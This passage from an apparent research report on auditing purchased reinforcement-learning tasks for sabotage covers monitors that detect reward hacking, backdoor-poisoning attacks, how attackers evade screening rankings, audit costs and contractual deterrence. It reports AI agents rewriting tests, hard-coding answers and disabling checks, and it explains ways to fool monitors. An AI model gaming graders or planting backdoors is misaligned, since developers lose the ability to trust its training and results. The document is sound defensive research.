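The 1% false alarm rate is optimistic. If 5% of tasks have an accidental fault that makes the grader too lenient, as in the earlier example, a screener that flags every lenient grader will produce about 5,000 false alarms. Reviewers can also be wrong about the tasks the screener flags, as Anthropic's were when they dismissed correct warnings, so s applies to those tasks too.

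### What automated monitors catch

Researchers usually call such screeners monitors. Nearly all published tests of monitors are about detecting reward hacking, and in most of them the monitor screens rollouts instead of tasks.

The best results come from a detector trained to find one family of tricks. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to solve programming-contest problems and make the tests pass by any means necessary. It often cheated, for example by rewriting the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. They used 133,009 of its rollouts to train simple classifiers on the model's internal states (the numbers it computes while it writes) and on features of the finished code. On new problems, the combined detector caught 99% of the rollouts that cheated and flagged 1% of the others. It takes about 8 milliseconds per rollout, so a developer could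 plausibly run it on every rollout.

An AI model supplied most of the labels behind these figures. One annotator, who used a language model to help read the code, checked 305 of them and agreed with 97.0%. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a check on the labels, not a measurement of their error rate. The labels could be wrong more than 1% of the time, so the detector's true error rates may differ from the reported ones. A bigger limitation for an audit is that the detector learned from more than 26,000 examples of cheating, and a developer has no such collection for an attack it doesn't know about.

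General-purpose language models don't need those examples, but they miss more. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents HackBench, a set of 169 rollouts in which AI agents cheat at machine-learning research. In 41 of them, the agent cheated on its own. The researchers made the other 128 by using a language model to insert cheating commands into real rollouts and adjust the later output to match. The median rollout has 264 commands, only one of which involves cheating.

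The best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the cheating commands in an average rollout, and about 30% of the commands it flagged were innocent. This could save a reviewer much of the reading in a long rollout. But every rollout in the set contains cheating, so the test doesn't show how often the model would flag a clean one, which mainly determines the reviewers' workload. The 73% figure may also be too high, because Li and colleagues used another AI model to find the 41 natural cases, and any cheating it missed is not in the set.

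Models detect cheating better when they can compare several rollouts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested monitors on 517 coding rollouts, 249 of them honest, which an AI model wrote and three software engineers checked. The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged rollouts one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. These scores are F1 averages, which combine misses and false alarms, so they don't measure the share of cheating it caught. Newer models would probably score higher.

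The monitors also did better when more of the group was honest. This is a reason for auditors to compare rollouts from different tasks, since all the attempts at one poisoned task may show the same behaviour, and comparing them only with each other would then reveal nothing.

Using several different models as monitors may add less than it seems to. In a sample that Deshpande and colleagues examined closely, the three best models agreed with one another 90.9% of the time, about as often as repeated runs of the same model did (90.1%).

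### Honest failures and new tricks

A monitor also has to tell cheating from honest failure, because both can produce an undeserved score. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested this with an agent that matched orders to delivery records. The agent could raise its score by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without doing the work. In 60 rollouts, it tried to cheat 14 times and failed honestly 35 times.

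A monitor with 8 billion parameters caught 4 of the 14 cheating attempts and flagged none of the 35 honest failures. With a different prompt, it caught 13 attempts but also flagged 20 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 and flagged one honest failure. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14 with one false alarm. This is unsurprising because the rules use the same definitions of cheating as the labels.

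Kezendirane then scripted a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The agent added orders from outside the task and completed them, which raised the share of orders completed. Neither the rules nor Gemini flagged any of 25 such rollouts. Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly but didn't class them as manipulation, even when its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. The small monitor flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened, such as the removal of required orders. A reviewer who checked those explanations might well have dismissed the warnings.

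The fixed rules had an h of 1 for the known tricks and 0 for the new one, even though nobody had designed the new trick to evade them. They are still worth running because they take few resources to run and reliably catch attacks that the developer already knows about.

### What a rollout leaves out

In one experiment, a monitor did worse than chance. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the task description, the rollout and the final score, and asked whether the agent had cheated. By majority vote over three tries, it flagged 35% of the cheating runs (h) and 62.5% of the honest ones (f). Flagged items contain a higher share of bad ones than the whole pool only if h is greater than f. Here, reviewers who read only the flagged rollouts would find cheating about half as often, per rollout read, as reviewers who picked at random.

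The paper's own system, BenchShield, also uses records from the host, the computer that runs the environment. It reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and about 96% of those verdicts were correct. It caught 50 of 60 cheating runs and wrongly flagged 3 of 84 honest ones. The comparison with the language model is rough, because the two tests used different sets of runs and the cheating runs in the second test were replays of known exploits.

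Host records and the grader's source code help because a rollout shows only what the agent tried to do. The source code shows which of those actions could affect the score, and the host's log shows whether they did. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that had to prove a theorem tampered with some stored build files, but these never reached the grader. The file it submitted also switched off the proof checker's most important check, which earned the agent full reward. From the rollout alone, a reviewer would see two suspicious actions and could not be sure which one had worked.

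Extra evidence helps only if the monitor can use it. When Kezendirane added a list of exactly what each action had changed, Gemini caught 9 of the 14 attempts, down from 11, and the small monitor flagged more honest runs. BenchShield checks the host's log with a fixed program and uses language models only for questions that need interpretation, such as whether a downloaded file was a legitimate source or a leaked answer key. With those models included, checking one run costs $5 to $10, which is too expensive to do for every rollout in a large training run.

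This table applies the measured error rates to 100,000 rollouts, 200 of which contain cheating. It counts runs without a verdict as passed.

| Monitor | Share of cheating caught | Honest runs flagged | Rollouts people would have to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector (Jiang and colleagues) | 99% | 1% | about 1,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Kezendirane) | 64% | 3% | about 3,000 |
| Program and models with host records (Zheng and colleagues) | 83% | 4% | about 3,700 |
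| Language model with the rollout only (Zheng and colleagues) | 35% | 62.5% | about 62,400 |

The figures for Gemini are very uncertain. One false alarm in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%, which would leave reviewers about 15,000 rollouts to read.

BenchShield also scans a task's files before any agent attempts it, which is closer to what an auditor of purchased tasks needs. On three benchmarks, five scans together found the complete route behind 77% to 100% of known exploits, and a single scan found 66% to 95% on average. These percentages don't measure how many sound tasks the scan would flag. The scan also cannot find weaknesses outside the task's files. In one run, an agent used the service that managed its container to get its answer into a protected folder, and none of the task's files mentioned that service.

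### Would a monitor notice a poisoned task?

These tests don't show how well monitors would detect a task built to plant a backdoor. A model that games its grader usually does something it shouldn't, such as editing a test or reading hidden answers. But in a poisoned task, the model may follow the instructions and the grader may work as it should.

In the attack by Guo and colleagues, each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary problem, for example in mathematics, with a harmful request, and includes examples in which the response ends as soon as the model refuses. A refusal therefore leaves the problem unsolved and earns no reward, while a response that complies can go on to the correct answer and earn the reward. The grader checks only the answer and scores it correctly. A monitor that looks for tampering would find none, and host records would show a normal run.

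A simple filter for harmful requests would probably flag those prompts, so h could be high for this attack. The same filter would be useless against tasks that reward slightly insecure code. Nobody seems to have measured h for either kind of task.

Watching the rewards for anything unusual may not reveal poisoned tasks either. The training curves in Guo and colleagues' experiments looked almost the same with and without the poisoned tasks. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes an attack in which the supplier of a simulator plants a backdoor without changing or seeing the agent's rewards. Its experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

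Attackers could also exploit a weakness that Deshpande and colleagues found in monitors. The monitors often treated a user's acceptance of a dubious solution, or an agent's openness about what it was doing, as a sign that nothing was wrong. Whoever writes a task also writes its instructions, so a saboteur could include a sentence that authorises the suspicious behaviour. A developer could test for this by adding such sentences to some of the planted defects it uses to measure its reviewers' recognition rate, and running the screener on those defects too.

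### Attackers who target the ranking

A screener can rank tasks by how suspicious they look instead of just flagging or passing them, and people can read from the top until they run out of time. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested such rankings against an attacker who knows about them. They used 50,000 small photographs and an attack that changes only the labels. With 3% of the labels changed, a model trained on the photographs misclassified nearly every picture of one kind of subject, such as dogs, when the picture contained a faint trigger pattern.

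Their audits rank the photographs by how badly each label fits its photograph, delete the most suspicious ones and train a new model on the rest. The best ranking compares each photograph with the average photograph of every class. It cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% on trucks and deer, the easiest pair of classes, and from 94.7% to 24.3% on dogs and cats.

Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the auditor's scoring code, so he could choose label changes that the ranking would miss. In the test with dogs and cats, the best ranking now found only 1.4% of the changed labels. A cruder one, which counts how many of a picture's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, found 58.5% of the same changes. It has only 21 possible scores, so an attacker has fewer differences between scores to exploit. At one level of secrecy, he could make 579 changes undetected by the best ranking,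 but only 5 undetected by the cruder one.

Switching to a ranking that the attacker hadn't targeted did not help much. In a further test, the attacker targeted the best ranking and the auditor deleted the most suspicious 5% of the data. The attack succeeded 24% of the time when the auditor used that ranking and 22% when the auditor used the cruder one, a difference that could be chance. Either audit reduced the success rate by only four or five percentage points compared with no audit.

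Even so, the rankings were useful because evading them weakened the attack. The attacker's dogs-and-cats attack would have succeeded less than 30% of the time even with no audit, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who made no effort to hide. The label changes that looked most natural were also less effective. We don't know whether poisoned training tasks involve the same trade-off. The attacker in this experiment could only relabel existing photographs, while someone who writes a task from scratch has far more freedom to make it both effective and ordinary-looking.

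The same neighbour-counting check was very accurate when it used a model that had never seen the poisoned labels, but barely better than guessing when it used a model trained on them. A developer should therefore be wary of screening tasks with the model it is training on them, or with one trained on the same supplier's earlier deliveries.

Choosing a screener by its standard accuracy score can also lead to the wrong choice. On the dogs and cats data, an established method for finding label errors scored slightly higher than the best ranking (0.959 against 0.951, where 0.5 is guessing), but the attack still worked 67% of the time after its use, compared with 26% for the best ranking. The score reflects the order of the whole list, while an audit uses only the top. For a task audit, the better measure is how many planted defects appear among the tasks reviewers will have time to read.

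Reading from the top of a ranking is not random sampling, however far down the list reviewers get. A team with time for 4,000 tasks could read the 1,000 most suspicious and draw the other 3,000 at random from the rest. With s = 0.5, the random sample alone would have a 95% chance of catching an attack whose 200 tasks all ranked below the top 1,000. If the team instead read the 4,000 most suspicious tasks, it would have no chance of catching an attacker who kept all his tasks out of the top 4,000.

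## What does an audit cost, and when is it worth paying for?

Spot-checking a pool of 10,000 purchased tasks would probably cost between $37,000 and $223,000 for a 95% chance of catching an attack that uses 200 of them. Buying the tasks and training on them costs tens of millions of dollars, so the audit adds less than 1% to the total. Whether it is worth paying for depends on how much damage a poisoned model would do, which is much harder to estimate.

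### What developers pay for tasks

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026 said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, with rare, complex software tasks at $20,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Tasks cost four to five times as much if the supplier agrees not to sell them to anyone else.

Suppliers also charge for environments. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain heard that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. If an environment supports 200 tasks, the website copy adds about $100 to the cost of each task, and the Slack copy adds about $1,500.

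The best coding tasks may now cost over $10,000 each, according to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese report on a July 2026 discussion among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis. Such a task can take an engineer a full day to design. In China, developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420) for a record of how someone used an app, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a piece of office work, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

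Other tasks cost very little. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline that turned 450,000 GitHub code changes into 21,336 working tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub.

### What developers spend on training with them

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the computing cost per task from the price at which a developer could otherwise sell that computing. They assumed 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt, and $15 per million tokens, which was the price of xAI's model Grok 4:

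64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per training run

They also assumed that a developer uses each task in five runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

The estimate of $2,400 per task could easily be wrong by a factor of five or more. The authors' company, Mechanize, sells training tasks, and the article argues that developers should pay more for them. The estimate assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt, which was a forecast for the following year. Attempts at the time averaged about 100,000, which would reduce the total to $480. The selling price also includes profit. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's margin on such sales at 85% or more. If the margin on Grok 4 were the same, computing would account for at most $360 of the $2,400.

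Other estimates differ by even more. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a cost of $10 to $1,000 for training on a hard software task, and a commenter thought this was 10 to 100 times too low.

### What a review costs

Recruiters for AI developers were advertising up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for physicists and $400 for lawyers in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor says it pays its contractors an average of $86 an hour (Fortune, 2026), and its *AI Trainer Salary* gives $75 to $200 for expert work. Academic projects can pay far less. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports wages of about $9 an hour in Beijing for annotators with experience in AI safety.

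Published reviews take between one and about three hours per task. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), three professionals checked an AI judge's verdicts on coding tasks against the bug report, the reference fix, the submitted fix and the logs. They averaged one task an hour. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of office tasks on a computer, two people each completed every task from start to finish. The median task takes one person 1.6 hours, or about three hours for the pair. Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks each received about three hours of review.

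None of these reviewers were looking for sabotage, so an auditor has to guess how much longer a review would take if they were. The budget below assumes that a cheap review takes one hour at $100 an hour and an expensive one takes three hours at $200 an hour, for a total of $600. The recognition rate s is set at 0.4 for both, slightly below the 46% of programmers who found the harder flaw in the code-review experiment when told to look for security issues.

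### A worked budget

With 200 poisoned tasks, s = 0.4 and a target of 95%, the auditor has to review about 3.7% of the pool.

| | 10,000 tasks | 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews needed | 372 | 3,717 |
| Audit at $100 per review | $37,200 | $371,700 |
| Audit at $600 per review | $223,200 | $2.2 million |
| Purchase at $200 to $2,000 per task | $2 million to $20 million | $20 million to $200 million |
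| Computing at $2,400 per task | $24 million | $240 million |

The audit costs between 0.1% and 0.9% of the combined spending on tasks and computing. Spread over the whole pool, it adds $4 to $22 per task, which is up to 1.1% of the price of a $2,000 task and up to 11% of the price of a $200 task. If a developer generates tasks automatically for $1 each, the audit costs more than the tasks.

The budget leaves out management, the investigation of suspicious tasks, and the planted defects needed to measure s. Reading 100 planted defects would add 27% to the smaller audit.

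Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Three people who each review eight tasks a day would finish 372 reviews in 16 working days, but 3,717 reviews would take them 155 working days, or about seven months. A developer could hire more people, but one supplier told Barber and Denain that it is hard to manage experts and control the quality of their work, though not that hard to find them.

Teams already do spot checks as large as the smaller audit. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes manual checks of over 500 randomly sampled examples from the system that produced its training rewards, though checking a factual claim is probably quicker than reviewing a coding task.

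### How the bill changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The ranges run from $100 to $600 per review.

| Plan | Reviews, 10,000 tasks | Cost | Reviews, 100,000 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, D = 200, one reader | 372 | $37,000 to $223,000 | 3,717 | $372,000 to $2.2 million |
| 99% instead of 95% | 570 | $57,000 to $342,000 | 5,691 | $569,000 to $3.4 million |
| D = 50 instead of 200 | 1,454 | $145,000 to $872,000 | 14,539 | $1.5 million to $8.7 million |
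| Two readers per task | 466 | $47,000 to $280,000 | 4,646 | $465,000 to $2.8 million |

The assumed number of poisoned tasks again matters most. Having two readers check each task costs 25% more than having one for the same detection probability, assuming their misses are independent. If they always missed the same tasks, using two readers would cost twice as much as using one.

Benchmark makers often have several people review each task anyway, because they want every task they keep to be sound. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), one senior or two junior reviewers screened each candidate, and then at least two senior reviewers re-examined each of the 100 selected tasks.

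The same arithmetic shows when a more expensive review is worth buying. Let w be the price of one review and b the accepted chance of a miss. The total bill is

w × n = (w/s) × N(1 − b^(1/D))

so the cheaper method is the one with the lower w/s. A $600 review has to recognise six times as much poison as a $100 review to justify its price. If the cheap review has an s of 0.4, no expensive one can do that, because s cannot exceed 1. If the attacker's poison is so subtle that the cheap review recognises only 5% of it, a $600 review that recognises 40% is the better buy.

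Developers that buy the same non-exclusive tasks could also split an audit, if they were willing to share their findings with competitors. Split among five developers, the smaller audit would take about 75 reviews each.

### When to stop buying reviews

The 95% target is only a convention. A developer that could estimate its losses would buy another review as long as the review cost less than the loss it was expected to prevent. Let M(n) be the chance of missing the attack after n reviews (1 − P), q the chance that somebody has poisoned the pool, and L the extra loss if the audit misses the poison instead of catching it. The developer should buy the next review while

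w < q × L × [M(n) − M(n+1)]

For a large pool, the term in brackets is approximately

(sD/N) × M(n)

In the smaller example, sD/N is 0.8%. Each review has about this chance of exposing the attack, but it makes a difference only if all the earlier ones have missed it. After 372 reviews, the chance that they have all missed it is 5%, so the next review lowers that chance by only 0.04 percentage points.

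The table shows the effect of buying reviews in batches of 100. Its last two columns give the smallest expected loss, q × L, that would justify each batch.

| Reviews in total | P | Fall in the chance of a miss from the last 100 | q × L needed at $100 per review | q × L needed at $600 per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 55 points | $18,000 | $109,000 |
| 200 | 80% | 25 points | $40,000 | $242,000 |
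| 300 | 91% | 11 points | $90,000 | $540,000 |
| 400 | 96% | 5 points | $201,000 | $1.2 million |
| 500 | 98% | 2 points | $452,000 | $2.7 million |
| 600 | 99% | 1 point | $1.0 million | $6.1 million |

Suppose the developer sees a 1% chance of an attack and expects a missed one to cost $50 million, so q × L is $500,000. Applying the rule one review at a time, the developer would stop after about 460 reviews if each costs $100, when P is 97.5%, and after about 240 if each costs $600, when P is 85%.

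With the same expected loss and a pool of 100,000 tasks, each review is a tenth as likely to expose the attack. The first review is worth $400, so at $600 per review the developer should buy none. At $100, it should stop after about 1,740 reviews, with P at 75%. However, a developer that buys ten times as many tasks may be training a more valuable model, and would then have more to lose.

The rule treats q as fixed. An audit that suppliers know about may also deter some attacks, which would make the early reviews worth more than the table shows.

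### Why the loss is hard to estimate

The cost of repeating the training is the easiest part of L to calculate. At Erdil and colleagues' $480 per task, one run on 10,000 tasks costs $4.8 million. If that were the whole loss and the chance of an attack were 1%, q × L would be $48,000, which would justify about 170 reviews at $100 each but none at $600.

A successful backdoor could cost far more than that, but there is no known case of a poisoned purchased task from which to estimate the loss. The attacker might never use the backdoor, or might use it to put security holes in the software of thousands of customers. Rare disasters can make up most of the average loss. If 99 in 100 missed attacks cost $5 million and the other costs $10 billion, the average is about $105 million, and 95% of it comes from the one disaster. So a small change in the guessed chance of a disaster would greatly change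 the recommended sample size.

The developer may also bear only part of the damage, because it may never have to compensate customers whose systems are broken into. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore buy fewer reviews than would be best for everyone.

It may be more useful to start with a planned audit and work out how large the potential loss must be to justify it. The last of the 372 reviews is worth buying only if q × L is at least $246,000 at $100 per review, or about $1.5 million at $600. If the chance of an attack is 1%, the loss L must be at least $25 million at the lower price or $148 million at the higher one. If the chance is one in a thousand, L must be ten times as large. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, and a setback that wasted 1% of that would cost $190 million. For a developer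 of that size, the 372 reviews look like a good purchase even if attacks are quite unlikely.

### What else the reviews pay for

Reviewers who look for sabotage also find broken tasks, and removing a broken task before training saves the computing it would have wasted. If that computing costs $2,400 per task, a $100 review pays for itself if it has at least a 4.2% chance of finding a broken task that would have wasted the full amount. A $600 review needs a 25% chance. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its own environments for problems during its 2026 freeze. If 10% of reviews found a task that would have wasted the full $2,400, each review would save $240 on average, so the $100 review would be worth buying for every task in the pool, even if nobody had tried to poison one.

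This is too optimistic, because cheaper checks would find many of the same faults. Buchanan and colleagues' AI agents flagged 71% of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that the maintainers later repaired. Their findings had influenced the list of repairs, so the true rate may be lower. If agents had already removed 71% of the broken tasks, the human reviews would save about $70 each instead of $240.

People still found faults that the agents had missed. Buchanan and colleagues tried the same method on 34 random tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index. The agents flagged 14, and human reviewers confirmed 12 of those. The reviewers also read the other 20 and found faults including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible correct answers.

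Repairing a task can be more useful than deleting it. In five of the Terminal-Bench tasks, repairs mainly to the graders raised the success rate from at most 15% to over 50%, because the old graders had rejected valid solutions. Reinforcement learning with graders like the old ones would have trained the model away from correct solutions.

A developer can also use a random sample to estimate the quality of the whole purchase. If 10% of 372 sampled tasks are broken, the rate for the whole pool is probably between about 7% and 13%. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy, and an audit would give them one of the numbers they need.

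To include these benefits in the stopping rule, the developer subtracts the average saving from w. A saving of $240 would cut the net price of a $600 review to $360. In the pool of 100,000 tasks, the first review was worth $400 as protection against sabotage, so the saving would make it just worth buying. But one review serves both purposes only if the reviewer looks for both kinds of problem, which may take more hours than assumed here.

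## Can audits and penalties keep suppliers honest?

Penalties can deter a supplier that would lose more by getting caught than it could gain from sabotage. But a supplier can't pay more than it owns, and a dishonest contractor inside an honest firm may lose only a job. Penalties on the firm still give it a reason to check its own people.

### What a failed audit can cost

Contracts between AI developers and environment suppliers are mostly private. Kourabi and Patel report that most suppliers sell under exclusive contracts. They also believe Anthropic makes its suppliers use particular software frameworks in most domains, which should make it easier to run the same checks on every delivery. Auriel W says researchers throw away a supplier's work if it ruins a training run.

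Military purchasing has published terms for suppliers whose lots fail inspection. Under *MIL-DTL-642E*, a US military specification, the supplier may repair or remove the defective items and offer the lot again, but must disclose the earlier rejection. The buyer then inspects the lot under stricter rules. *MIL-PRF-24236D*, a specification for switches, requires a check of every item in a rejected lot, then a new sample with no defects.

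These terms suit honest mistakes. If a delivery was sabotaged, sending it back for repair would show the saboteur which tasks the reviewers had caught and let him make the rest harder to detect. A developer that suspects sabotage should keep the delivery as evidence and withhold payment while it investigates.

Suppose a supplier sells 2,000 tasks for $1 million, its whole contract for the quarter. Somebody offers it $2 million to get 50 poisoned tasks past the audit, and reviewers recognise half of the poisoned tasks they read (s = 0.5). As before, cheating stops paying when P exceeds g/(g + F), where g is the supplier's gain if the attack succeeds and F is its loss if the audit catches the attack.

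| What the supplier loses if caught | F | P needed | Tasks to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for the 50 poisoned tasks | $25,000 | 99% | 337 |
| Payment for the whole delivery | $1 million | 67% | 87 |
| The whole payment and a $500,000 deposit | $1.5 million | 57% | 68 |
| The whole payment and $17 million in damages | $18 million | 10% | 9 |

Withholding payment for the entire delivery penalizes a supplier much more than withholding it only for the poisoned tasks. If the developer reads 125 tasks, P is about 80%, and a supplier that accepts the $2 million offer would lose $400,000 on average.

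By the same condition, the largest offer an audit can deter is F × P/(1 − P). If the supplier can lose only the quarter's $1 million, an audit with a P of 80% deters offers up to $4 million, and one with a P of 95% deters offers up to $19 million. If there is a 10% chance that reviewers cannot recognise the attacker's kind of poison, P cannot exceed 90%, so the audit cannot deter an offer above $9 million, however many tasks they read.

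A deposit works only while the developer still holds it, and a backdoor may be discovered long after delivery. The contract could let the developer hold the deposit for a year and state that passing the audit does not excuse sabotage discovered later. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) provides a precedent, since under it an agreed acceptable defect rate gives the contractor no right to supply any defective item.

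### Fewer audits or larger penalties?

The last row of the table follows an argument from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). If offenders care only about their average gain, deterrence depends on the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. A government could therefore halve the probability, double the punishment and have the same amount of crime, while spending less on police and courts. Taken to its extreme, the argument favours catching very few offenders and punishing them ruinously.

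A task developer would save little this way. Moving from the second row to the last cuts 78 reviews, which saves at most about $47,000 at $600 each, but it lowers the chance of catching a saboteur who ignores the penalty from 67% to 10%.

Becker also gave reasons to doubt the extreme version. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and early estimates for seven serious crimes usually showed this pattern. Judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. A developer's staff might similarly hesitate to report a suspicion that could bankrupt a supplier they have worked with for years.

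Economists have also asked which reports are worth checking when every check costs money. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a party that knows its own income and another that must pay to verify it. If the checks follow a fixed rule, the best contract resembles a loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender checks the books only when the borrower says it cannot pay.

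Townsend then showed that random checks can do better. In his example, the borrower's income is either high or low, and under the fixed rule the lender verifies every claim of low income. Verifying only some of these claims costs less, and a borrower with a high income still tells the truth, because a borrower caught lying ends up with nothing.

Every supplier will say that its tasks are clean, so a developer has to check some of these claims even when nothing looks suspicious. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, Mookherjee and Png (1989) studied a similar problem in taxation. They found that in very general circumstances a tax authority should audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers it audits and finds truthful.

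The reward is useful for task audits because it doesn't depend on what the supplier owns. If the developer pays a bonus B after every audit that finds nothing, a supplier that gets caught loses the bonus as well, and the threshold becomes

P > g / (g + F + B)

In the example, a $500,000 bonus lowers the threshold from 67% to 57%, just as the deposit does. However, the developer has to pay the bonus for every honest delivery it audits, while returning an honest supplier's deposit costs it nothing.

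### Tighter and lighter sampling

A buyer can also make later inspections depend on the results of earlier ones. Under the Department of Defense's 1989 rules, inspection starts at a normal level and becomes tighter if the buyer rejects two out of five or fewer consecutive lots. It returns to normal after the buyer accepts five lots in a row. If the buyer rejects five lots during tightened inspection, sampling stops until the supplier corrects the cause. *MIL-STD-1916*, a later standard, also requires the supplier to correct the cause before inspection returns to normal.

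*Attribute Sampling Plans* shows the effect with two plans that each sample 20 items. The normal plan accepts a lot if the sample contains at most one defect, and the tightened plan accepts it only if the sample contains none. If 8% of the items are defective, the normal plan rejects fewer than half of the lots, while the tightened plan rejects more than 80%. But the tightened plan also rejects about a third of lots with only 2% defective items, which most suppliers would not accept permanently. Switching between the plans spares a good supplier most of these rejections and soon increases rejections for a supplier whose quality slips.

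Suppliers with a clean record can earn lighter inspection. The Department of Defense allows it after ten accepted lots, if the samples contained few defects in total and production is steady. The international standard, ISO 2859-1, uses points instead, and a supplier needs 30 according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. Under a zero-acceptance plan, the supplier earns two points for each accepted lot and goes back to zero after a rejection, so it needs 15 accepted lots in a row, which would take almost four years with quarterly deliveries.

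This system works for a factory whose defect rate changes gradually, but a saboteur can deliver clean tasks until the inspections become lighter. In one of the textbook's examples, the sample for lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items falls from 125 to 50. If the developer made that change in the example above, P would fall from 80% to 47%. The supplier would then gain about $600,000 on average by accepting the $2 million offer, instead of losing $400,000.

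The military rules suggest a way to avoid this, because they apply the switches separately to each class of defect. A developer could check less for ordinary faults after a clean record but always check for sabotage often enough to deter it. It might also wait for a second failed delivery before tightening checks for careless graders, but stop accepting deliveries after one confirmed case of sabotage.

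### A supplier cannot lose more than it owns

The $17 million in damages deters a supplier only if the supplier can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. That person will take only as much care as if the damages were $30,000, because someone else bears the remaining $70,000.

According to Kourabi and Patel, almost all the new environment companies have early-stage funding and fewer than 20 employees. If the supplier in the example owns only $1 million besides the quarter's payment, F is $2 million instead of $18 million, and the threshold is 50% instead of 10%. If the developer relied on the damages clause and read nine tasks, the supplier could expect to gain about $1.6 million by cheating.

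These companies also have at most three customers each, so losing one could ruin them. That risk may deter the founders of a promising company more than any damages clause. It won't deter a company set up to carry out the attack, or one whose sponsor, such as a foreign government, will cover its losses. In those cases, checking who owns and funds a supplier before signing the contract would help more than a larger penalty.

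One remedy Shavell discusses for a shortage of assets is to require liability insurance. An insurer that can observe how carefully a supplier vets its contractors can charge careless suppliers more. Otherwise, insurance makes the supplier less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Insurance also works poorly against sabotage by the supplier itself, since contracts that cover conduct against public policy may be void. It seems better suited to the risk of a rogue contractor.

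Another remedy is to deal only with companies that have a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may exclude parties with few assets who ought to be able to take part. Requiring a large deposit could exclude environment companies in the same way. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic wants a wide range of competing suppliers to keep prices down, and a large deposit would conflict with that aim.

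If a supplier has few assets, a developer can deter it better by penalising the dangerous act instead of the eventual harm. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of a leak that would cause $10 million of damage. A $1 million fine that is sure to be imposed for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine after a leak, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it. Similarly, a contract for tasks could set a penalty for delivering a poisoned task, even if the backdoor hasn't harmed anyone. It could also penalise missing authorship records or undeclared subcontractors, which are much easier to prove than sabotage.

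### One dishonest contractor in an honest firm

We have assumed so far that the supplier decides whether to cheat. But a contractor who writes tasks for an honest supplier could also accept the money, and he would not bear the supplier's $1 million loss.

Mercor pays an average of $86 an hour, so a full-time contractor earns about $45,000 in a quarter. If he accepts $200,000 to plant the poison and risks only that pay, P has to exceed 82% to deter him. The developer would have to read 134 of the 2,000 tasks, compared with 87 to deter the firm from accepting $2 million. Even then, the threat works only if the supplier can tell who wrote the poisoned tasks.

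The supplier can do little to raise the contractor's penalty, F, beyond dismissing him or withholding his pay. Polinsky and Shavell argue that this limit is a reason for criminal penalties on employees, even when the employer can pay for all the harm. In their example, the threat of being fired doesn't stop a firm's employees from rigging bids, but the threat of prison might. Prison is a weak threat to a contractor who works under a false name or from a country that won't prosecute him.

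Penalising the firm is still worthwhile, because the firm can screen people and check their work in ways the developer cannot. Suppose there is a 2% chance each quarter that one of its contractors is a saboteur, and the developer's audit would catch him 80% of the time. If the firm then loses the whole $1 million payment, its expected loss is $16,000 per quarter, so background checks that stop half of all saboteurs are worth $8,000 per quarter to it. If it loses payment only for the 50 poisoned tasks, the same checks are worth $200 per quarter, and it probably won't run them.

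Pommey (2026) concludes that when workers may be unable to pay their fines, it matters how a regulator divides the penalty between a firm and its worker, and that in some cases the firm should bear the whole penalty.

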